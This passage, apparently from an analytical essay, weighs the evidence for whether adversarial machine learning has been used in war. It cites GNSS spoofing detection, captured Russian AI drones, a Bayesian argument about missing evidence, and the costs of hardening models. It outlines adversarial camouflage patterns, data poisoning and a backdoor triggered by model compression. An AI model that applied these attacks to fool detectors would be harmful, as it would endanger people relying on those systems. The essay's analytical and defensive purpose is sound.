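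The researchers compared the rules in fast16's surviving code with software of the period and identified three likely targets, including a program for simulating crashes and explosions. But The Hacker News names no facility where fast16 falsified a result. A surviving copy can be good evidence of an attacker's intent and methods without showing that the attack succeeded.

### Jamming that aircraft and ships record

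Armies jam satellite navigation by drowning out its signals, and spoof it by sending false ones. They rarely announce this, but it also affects civilians, who use the same signals as the targeted weapons. Airliners broadcast their positions twice a second, along with measures of how accurate those positions are, and anyone with a suitable receiver can collect the messages. The public map GPSJAM uses data from thousands of enthusiasts, and colours an area red if more than 10% of the aircraft there report low navigation accuracy.

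These broadcasts can also expose spoofing. In *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, Lo, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for airliners that seemed to jump an impossible distance or to circle too slowly to stay in the air. The size of the false circles also hinted at the intended targets. In Russia the circles were 2 to 11 kilometres across, which suggested that the spoofers were trying to mislead cruise missiles or large drones. In Myanmar they were 60 to 400 metres across, a better fit for small commercial drones.

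Ships provide similar evidence. In March 2026, during the conflict in the Middle East, about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman had trouble navigating, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026).

Evidence of spoofing can be missing where the fighting is heaviest. Lo and colleagues had detected spoofing near the border between India and Pakistan almost every day since May 2024. The detections stopped in late April and early May 2025, when the two countries were fighting in the air. This was probably because airliners were avoiding the area, not because the spoofing had stopped.

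Fixed instruments on the ground have exposed a subtler case. Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026), in *Chasing Lightning*, investigated bursts of interference, each lasting less than ten seconds, that had affected Europe, Greenland and Canada since 2019. Humphreys is the same engineer who commented on Russia's striped trucks. The team used public data from 165 ground stations that record the quality of navigation signals every second. To find short drops, they compared each reading with those a few seconds before and after:

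ξ = ½(z₊ − 2z + z₋)

Here z₋, z and z₊ are a signal's quality, in decibels, three seconds earlier, now and three seconds later. If the readings are 45, 39 and 45, then ξ is 6, the size of the drop. The team averaged ξ over all the satellites a station was tracking and set an alarm threshold that the average would exceed by chance once in 10,000 readings.

A single station would therefore raise about nine false alarms a day. But if false alarms at different stations are independent, two given stations would raise one in the same second only about once in three years. On 9 June 2021, 58 stations registered the same burst at once. Chance could not explain that, and no transmitter on the ground or on an aircraft could have reached all of them. Using raw signal recordings from two more receivers, the team traced the interference to a group of Russian early-warning satellites.

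Even here, the intent remains uncertain. The strongest bursts came mostly during business hours on working days, which suggests that people were involved, but not that they meant to disrupt navigation. Two earlier cases of interference from satellites apparently came from faulty or badly configured equipment. Ars Technica's *Tests suggest Russian satellites can jam GPS on a continental scale* (2026) likewise describes the purpose as unresolved. The purpose of the striped trucks, by contrast, is fairly clear, though their effect is unknown.

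### Which of these routes could expose an attack on AI

The precedents came to light after very different delays.

| Secret | Earliest known date | When the public learned of it | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | First used July 1943 | By August 1945 | Press reports after the war in Europe, then archives |
| Stuxnet, early version | In circulation by November 2007 | February 2013 | A surviving copy |
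| Stuxnet, later versions | First infections June 2009 | June 2010 | Copies on outsiders' computers |
| fast16 | Files created in 2005 | April 2026 | An uploaded copy and a leak |
| Russian satellite interference | First major burst October 2019 | Source identified June 2026 | Public ground stations |

Archives could reveal attacks on AI, as they revealed Germany's work on Düppel. An order to paint trucks in a computed pattern would show intent, and an enemy report that its detector had missed those trucks would show an effect. A historian would probably need both documents, from two countries with different rules and different reasons for keeping their files closed. The enemy's archive will contain no such report if the enemy never noticed that its detector had missed anything.

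Independent instruments help little, because civilians use the same navigation signals as the army but have no access to its detector. Satellites and bystanders can photograph the paint on a truck, but no one outside the army sees the scores its detector gave the truck. If the army used a commercially available model, outsiders could at least buy it and test it on the same pattern.

Data poisoning may leave even less public evidence. According to Breaking Defense, civilian researchers have repeatedly documented hostile content in the training data of widely used AI models. A private collection of battlefield footage is much harder to examine. If an enemy planted staged videos on social media, they might remain public for years, but outsiders would have to work out which ones were bait and whether any army had trained on them. A leak of the attacker's plans could identify the bait, and a leak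 of the victim's training set could show whether it was used.

### What captured drones have revealed

Confirmation would most likely come from a surviving copy of the model, which a captured drone might contain. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone used on the Sumy front. According to Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025), the agency described the drone's key feature as its ability to use AI to search for and select targets autonomously. The drone's computer is built around a Jetson Orin, a small AI processor made by the American company NVIDIA.

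The drone also carries a camera, a downward-facing laser sensor and a 128-gigabyte drive, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The agency suggested that the drone compares its camera footage with images stored on the drive. Accounts of the disclosure differ slightly on the computer board, which Hubina identifies as a Leetop A203 and the Long War Journal as an A603.

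An outsider can tell from a list of a drone's parts that it could run a model, but not how good the model is. Calibre Defence, for example, thinks the V2U could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself "if the models have been effectively trained". An outsider would also need the model's parameters and threshold to test whether a given pattern fools it, and Ukraine does not appear to have published them.

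Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, has described a similar computer on another Russian drone, the Molniya. He wrote that the drone had only a camera and a computer, and concluded that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network. TechRadar noted that independent confirmation was lacking. The hardware alone couldn't support Beskrestnov's conclusion, though he may have had other evidence.

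Ukraine has good reason to publish the parts it finds in Russian drones and withhold any model it extracts. Naming foreign chips on its government website, War & Sanctions, puts pressure on the suppliers. A working model would help its engineers design patterns against Russian drones, but publishing it would warn Russia to retrain. Russia would have the same reason to stay silent if it recovered the software from a Hornet. Stuxnet came to light because copies reached security companies that had no part in the operation and could gain customers by explaining it, whereas a captured drone usually goes to one of the two armies.

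The drones that survive are also unrepresentative. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone with automatic guidance for the last part of its flight. Ukrainian jamming brought it down in the Kherson region before it could lock on to a target. Such a drone may contain working software, but it has no record of how that software handled a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, drones with machine vision still generally relied on people to choose the target in mid-2025. Even a complete log from that period might therefore show only how well the drone followed the target its pilot had selected.

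A drone that misses its target because of an adversarial pattern might leave better evidence. If it finds nothing to attack, runs out of power and comes down without exploding, its drive could contain the model, the images of the patterned truck and the model's scores for them. But the drone would probably land in territory held by the army that painted the truck. That army could then confirm that its pattern worked, and would have good reason to keep that secret.

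## What the lack of confirmed cases is worth as evidence

The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that adversarial machine learning has not been used in combat, even though many obstacles stand between an attack and its public confirmation. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely it is that a real use would have become public by now, which varies greatly from one kind of attack to another.

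### A rule for silence

Let d be the chance that the public would have had confirmation by now if armies had used adversarial attacks in combat. If they have used them, the chance of silence is 1 − d. If they have not, silence is certain, assuming that nobody confirms an attack that never happened. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of use after silence = odds of use before × (1 − d)

Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that armies have used adversarial machine learning in combat, which is odds of 1 to 1. If d, the probability that such use would have led to a confirmed case, is 10%, the lack of confirmed cases lowers the odds to 0.9 to 1, a probability of about 47%. If d is 90%, the odds fall to 0.1 to 1, or about 9%.

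The assumption about false confirmations is safe only if the standard of proof is high. If a single press report were enough, Inside Telecom's article about American data poisoning would have counted as the first confirmed case in 2025, without evidence of any operation. An observer who requires all five facts will rarely accept a false case but will also miss many real ones, so a higher standard lowers d.

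The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong in general, though often close to right. The philosopher Matthew Brewer credits Elliott Sober with working this out in terms of probability, and traces the saying to nineteenth-century arguments about glaciers. Dugald Bell, the geologist who apparently coined it, did not always follow it. In 1897 he argued that the sea had not covered the land in the glacial period, because it would have left traces all over the country and people had found very few. In the terms used here, Bell thought d was high.

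The rule also requires a starting probability of use, and the lack of confirmed cases does little to reduce disagreement between people whose starting probabilities are far apart. With d at 10%, a starting probability of 80% falls to 78%, and one of 20% falls to 18%.

The value of d depends on how often armies have used attacks. If each use had an independent 1% chance of becoming public, d would be 1% for a single use but 63% for a hundred, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The lack of confirmed cases would then be much stronger evidence against frequent use than against a few trials. But the chances are probably not independent, because one secrecy rule can hide every case. If there were a 50% chance that something hid every case, d could never exceed 50%, and someone who initially thought use was 50% likely should not lower that estimate below 33%, however many attacks there may have been.

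As archives open and former soldiers write memoirs, d rises, so a lack of confirmed cases in 2050 would be stronger evidence than it is in December 2026.

### Which attacks the public would probably know about

Nobody can calculate d for real attacks, but it is possible to rank them.

| If this were true | Chance that the public would know by now | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Crews had put large, visible patterns on vehicles to fool a model | High | Striped trucks, probably painted for this purpose |
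| Garish computed patches were common on vehicles at the front in Ukraine | Fairly high | No known case |
| A pattern had fooled a model in combat | Low | No confirmed case |
| Data poisoning had fooled a model in combat | Very low | No confirmed case |

The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that garish adversarial patches, like many of those made in laboratories, are not in wide use in Ukraine. Paint on a truck is hard to hide, and RFE/RL was reporting on Russia's striped trucks within days of the first photographs. If hundreds of trucks carried garish patches, somebody would probably have posted a picture, and one of the many researchers who work on patches would have recognised it. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence against the use of computed patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage, because few people would notice one in a photograph.

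Proof that a pattern worked is far less likely to surface. Someone on the victim's side has to notice the miss, still have the images and the model, establish that the pattern caused the miss, and publish the result. If each step had a 50% chance once the one before it had succeeded, d would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a pattern had worked would then lower that estimate only to 48% after seeing no confirmed cases. Leaks and captured documents could also reveal a success, which raises d somewhat, but a 50% chance of publication is probably too high for an army at war.

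The attacker's aim also affects d. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists three possible aims: to cause damage, to hide something, and to make operators lose faith in a system. Its example of the last is an attack that makes a security system treat stray cats as intruders until someone switches the system off. A drone crew would notice repeated false alarms much sooner than a truck that never appeared on the screen, though the crew might blame the alarms on a bad software update.

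Data poisoning leaves nothing to photograph, and outsiders cannot inspect a private training set. A related attack, triggered by compressing the model, could be even harder to find. Small computers such as NVIDIA's Jetson, the type in Russia's V2U drone, often run compressed models, for example with each parameter rounded from a 32-bit number to an 8-bit one. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite research in which the side effects of this compression trigger the attacker's chosen behaviour. An inspector who tested only the full-size model might find nothing wrong.

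So the lack of confirmed cases is fairly strong evidence against the widespread use of conspicuous computed patches in Ukraine, weak evidence against successful evasion, and almost no evidence about poisoning. People with very different views of the threat can all accept this, because they mainly argue about what attackers can do and would want to do.

### The argument that the threat is real

In *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's CSET, Lohn (2020) predicted that attacks on machine learning would become common because they are easy to carry out, work on every kind of model and are hard to defend against. To show how easy they are, Lohn used a photograph of a university building that an image classifier had labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. After changes too small for people to notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The attack took no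 more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier, and compared this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type.

The Belfer Center lists the military among the five areas most immediately affected and calls the danger "serious, widespread, and already here". It argues that attackers have a built-in advantage because a training set has a finite number of examples, while an attacker can invent endless variations. It compares detectors to the German analysts who mistook inflatable tanks in England for real ones before D-Day, since both matched patterns and could be fooled by someone who knew which ones.

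In 2025 Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER programme, told DARPA that attackers can exploit known weaknesses in AI, but that "we haven't fully explored" how they could combine them to cause real harm in battle. DARPA says the programme concentrates on ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years, so the agency evidently considers the question urgent.

These arguments show that models are vulnerable, but not that enemies exploit them. Lohn changed a digital file, whereas RAND's printed patches mostly failed when a drone filmed them. Lohn acknowledges that getting an attack to the victim can be difficult, and that a well-designed system may survive the failure of one model. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign may still brake if its laser scanner detects crossing traffic.

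Six years after Lohn's prediction, optimised attacks remain hard to find even in civilian life, where companies often keep logs and researchers can sometimes read them. Since d is higher there than in war, the scarcity of known civilian cases is stronger evidence that such attacks are rare. It suggests that ease alone does not make them common, but it does not refute Lohn, who gave no date and whose definition of an attack did not require optimisation.

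### The argument that the threat is exaggerated

Sceptics can make a good case without relying on the lack of confirmed cases. Raff and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows everything about a model usually has an easier way to do the same harm. Someone with enough access to a hospital's computers to alter a scan, so that a model misreads a cancer as harmless, could change the patient's record instead. Similarly, instead of stealing the model so that engineers can spend months designing paint to fool it, a spy inside a drone company could sabotage the next software update.

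Smith and Ingram, of Sandia, a US national laboratory, agree that ordinary hacking is often more practical, provided the attacker can reach the software. They point to more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The files exploited a flaw to run an attacker's code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. Smith and Ingram also write that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, citing the RAND study.

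Extra sensors make a visual pattern less useful. DARPA told teams applying to SABER that they would have to consider several sensors, such as a drone's ordinary and thermal cameras. For example, a pattern might raise the ordinary camera's miss rate from 20% to 80%, while the thermal camera misses 30% of vehicles with or without it. If the two cameras' errors are independent and a detection by either one is enough, the pattern would raise the combined miss rate only from 6% to 24%.

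A conspicuous pattern can also draw attention to the person or vehicle it is meant to conceal. Raff and colleagues make this point about a patterned hat designed to defeat face recognition, since anyone who sees the pattern can tell that the wearer has something to hide. Black-and-white stripes on a military truck have the same drawback.

The argument about cheaper methods is strongest for attackers who already have access to the enemy's computers. A truck crew has no such access, and paint may be the cheapest method available to it. The standard Hornet drone appears to rely on daytime cameras, so it would not have the protection of extra sensors. An attack can also be worthwhile without being reliable. With invented figures, a $200 pattern on a $50,000 truck pays for itself if it saves one truck in 250.

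Raff and colleagues do not expect the present situation to last, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option if organisations fix their ordinary security weaknesses and leave their models as they are. They also classify white-box attacks as impractical for the average company, but add that they are not making a claim about any particular attacker. The evidence therefore supports the claim that most organisations have more urgent problems, but not that armies can ignore adversarial attacks.

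### The argument that attacks go unrecorded

Other people think that armies have already used adversarial attacks successfully and that secrecy and ambiguity have hidden them. The best argument for this view is that Ukraine uses machine vision in combat and Russian crews have apparently tried to fool it, so it would not be surprising if some attempts had worked. Because d is low, nobody would have heard about them.

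This answers the objection that a real attack would have become public, but it provides no evidence that one took place. The factor 1 − d cannot exceed 1, so a lack of reports can leave the odds of an attack almost unchanged but cannot raise them. It is therefore a mistake to become more confident of hidden attacks because nobody has reported any.

The belief can also become impossible to disprove. A determined believer can attribute missing reports to secrecy, denials to deception and failed trials to a badly chosen pattern. That amounts to setting d at zero, so no period without reports, however long, would count against the belief.

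A reasonable supporter of this view would say in advance what would count against it. Several findings could:

- An army reviews its stored footage, including the uneventful parts, and finds that its detectors missed patterned and plain vehicles equally often in the same conditions.
- Both sides open their archives after a war, and the files contain orders for paint but no designs, tests or reports of models that failed.
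- Skilled attackers with full access to the systems that armies use still cannot fool them outdoors.

Suppose someone is 70% sure that adversarial patterns have worked against a particular army's detectors, and agrees that if they have, a thorough review of footage would have an 80% chance of revealing it. If the review finds nothing, the odds fall from 7:3 to 1.4:3, and that person should now be about 32% sure. Someone whose confidence doesn't change at all should explain why the review could not have found the evidence.

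SABER may provide the third kind of finding. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, officials will spend three-quarters of the two-year programme building the team, developing its technology and conducting assessments. If a capable team fails, hidden successes will be less plausible, at least against the systems it attacked. A successful attack would remove one objection, but it wouldn't show that any enemy had done the same. The results may also stay secret.

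An army could measure part of d itself. Without warning its analysts, it could send 20 vehicles with patterns known to fool its detector through areas that its own drones patrol, then count how many of the misses the analysts discover. If they discovered two, the chance of noticing an attack of that kind would be roughly 10%, though an estimate from so small a test would be very uncertain. Brewer recommends something similar in geology, where researchers cannot expect much evidence from the distant past to survive. If they provisionally treat its absence as evidence, they have a reason to investigate whether it would have survived.

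### When it pays to harden a model

An army choosing a detector cannot wait for this dispute to end. It can buy a hardened model, one whose training makes it harder to fool, but hardening usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues worked out when the trade is worthwhile. In their calculation, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of all its predictions that involve an attack, and z is the accuracy lost through hardening. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks cause the hardened one no extra errors. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

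(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

The left side is the ordinary model's error rate, including successful attacks, and the right side is the hardened model's. The equation simplifies to z = pA. Hardening is therefore worthwhile only if the loss of accuracy is smaller than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the frequency of attack. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its predictions involve an attack, the break-even loss is 0.95 percentage points, which would leave the hardened model 94.05% accurate.

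The costs of errors are often unequal. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves a loan by mistake. An honest customer may return the money, whereas a fraudster will have moved it abroad. In war, an enemy is likely to save its best pattern for something valuable, such as a missile launcher. If an error caused by an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary one, their break-even condition becomes

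z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

For a model with 95% accuracy, the largest loss worth accepting, in percentage points, is as follows.

| Cost of an error caused by an attack | 0.1% of predictions attacked | 1% attacked | 10% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 0.1 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 10 times as much | 0.9 | 8.7 | 50 |
| 100 times as much | 8.6 | 47.7 | 87.2 |

No army would field a detector that had lost 87 points of accuracy. The extreme figures come from assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Raff and colleagues cite an upper limit of about a third for attackers with imperfect knowledge. If a third of attacks succeeded, the acceptable loss in the 94.05% example would shrink from 0.95 points to about 0.3. Hardening is also expensive because training a hardened model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and an army that retrains every few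 weeks would pay for that each time.

Suppose hardening a model would lower its accuracy by 5 percentage points. If an error caused by an attack does as much harm as any other error, hardening is worthwhile only if more than about 5.3% of predictions involve an attack. The threshold falls to 0.55% if an error caused by an attack does 10 times as much harm, and to 0.06% if it does 100 times as much. A commander may be able to estimate the harm from losing sight of a missile launcher, but cannot directly observe whether attacks make up 1% of encounters or 0.01%. The lack of publicly confirmed cases does not help, because a low d makes it compatible with either figure.

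Raff and colleagues suggest random audits, in which people carefully check a sample of the model's predictions. If reviewers check n encounters and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that attacks occur in less than about 3/n of encounters. They would need to check about 540 encounters without finding an attack to put the rate below 0.55%, and about 5,400 to put it below 0.06%. The sample would have to include vehicles that the detector missed, and the upper limit would cover only attacks that the reviewers could recognise. That limit might also go out of date quickly, because an enemy that discovers a weakness will use it more often.

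Some precautions take so little extra effort that they make sense even without a good estimate of p. Raff and colleagues note that regular retraining shortens the useful life of an attack, and armies already retrain their models to keep up with new vehicles and seasons. Saving detections that fall just below the threshold would also give auditors a place to start looking for the attacks the army needs to count.
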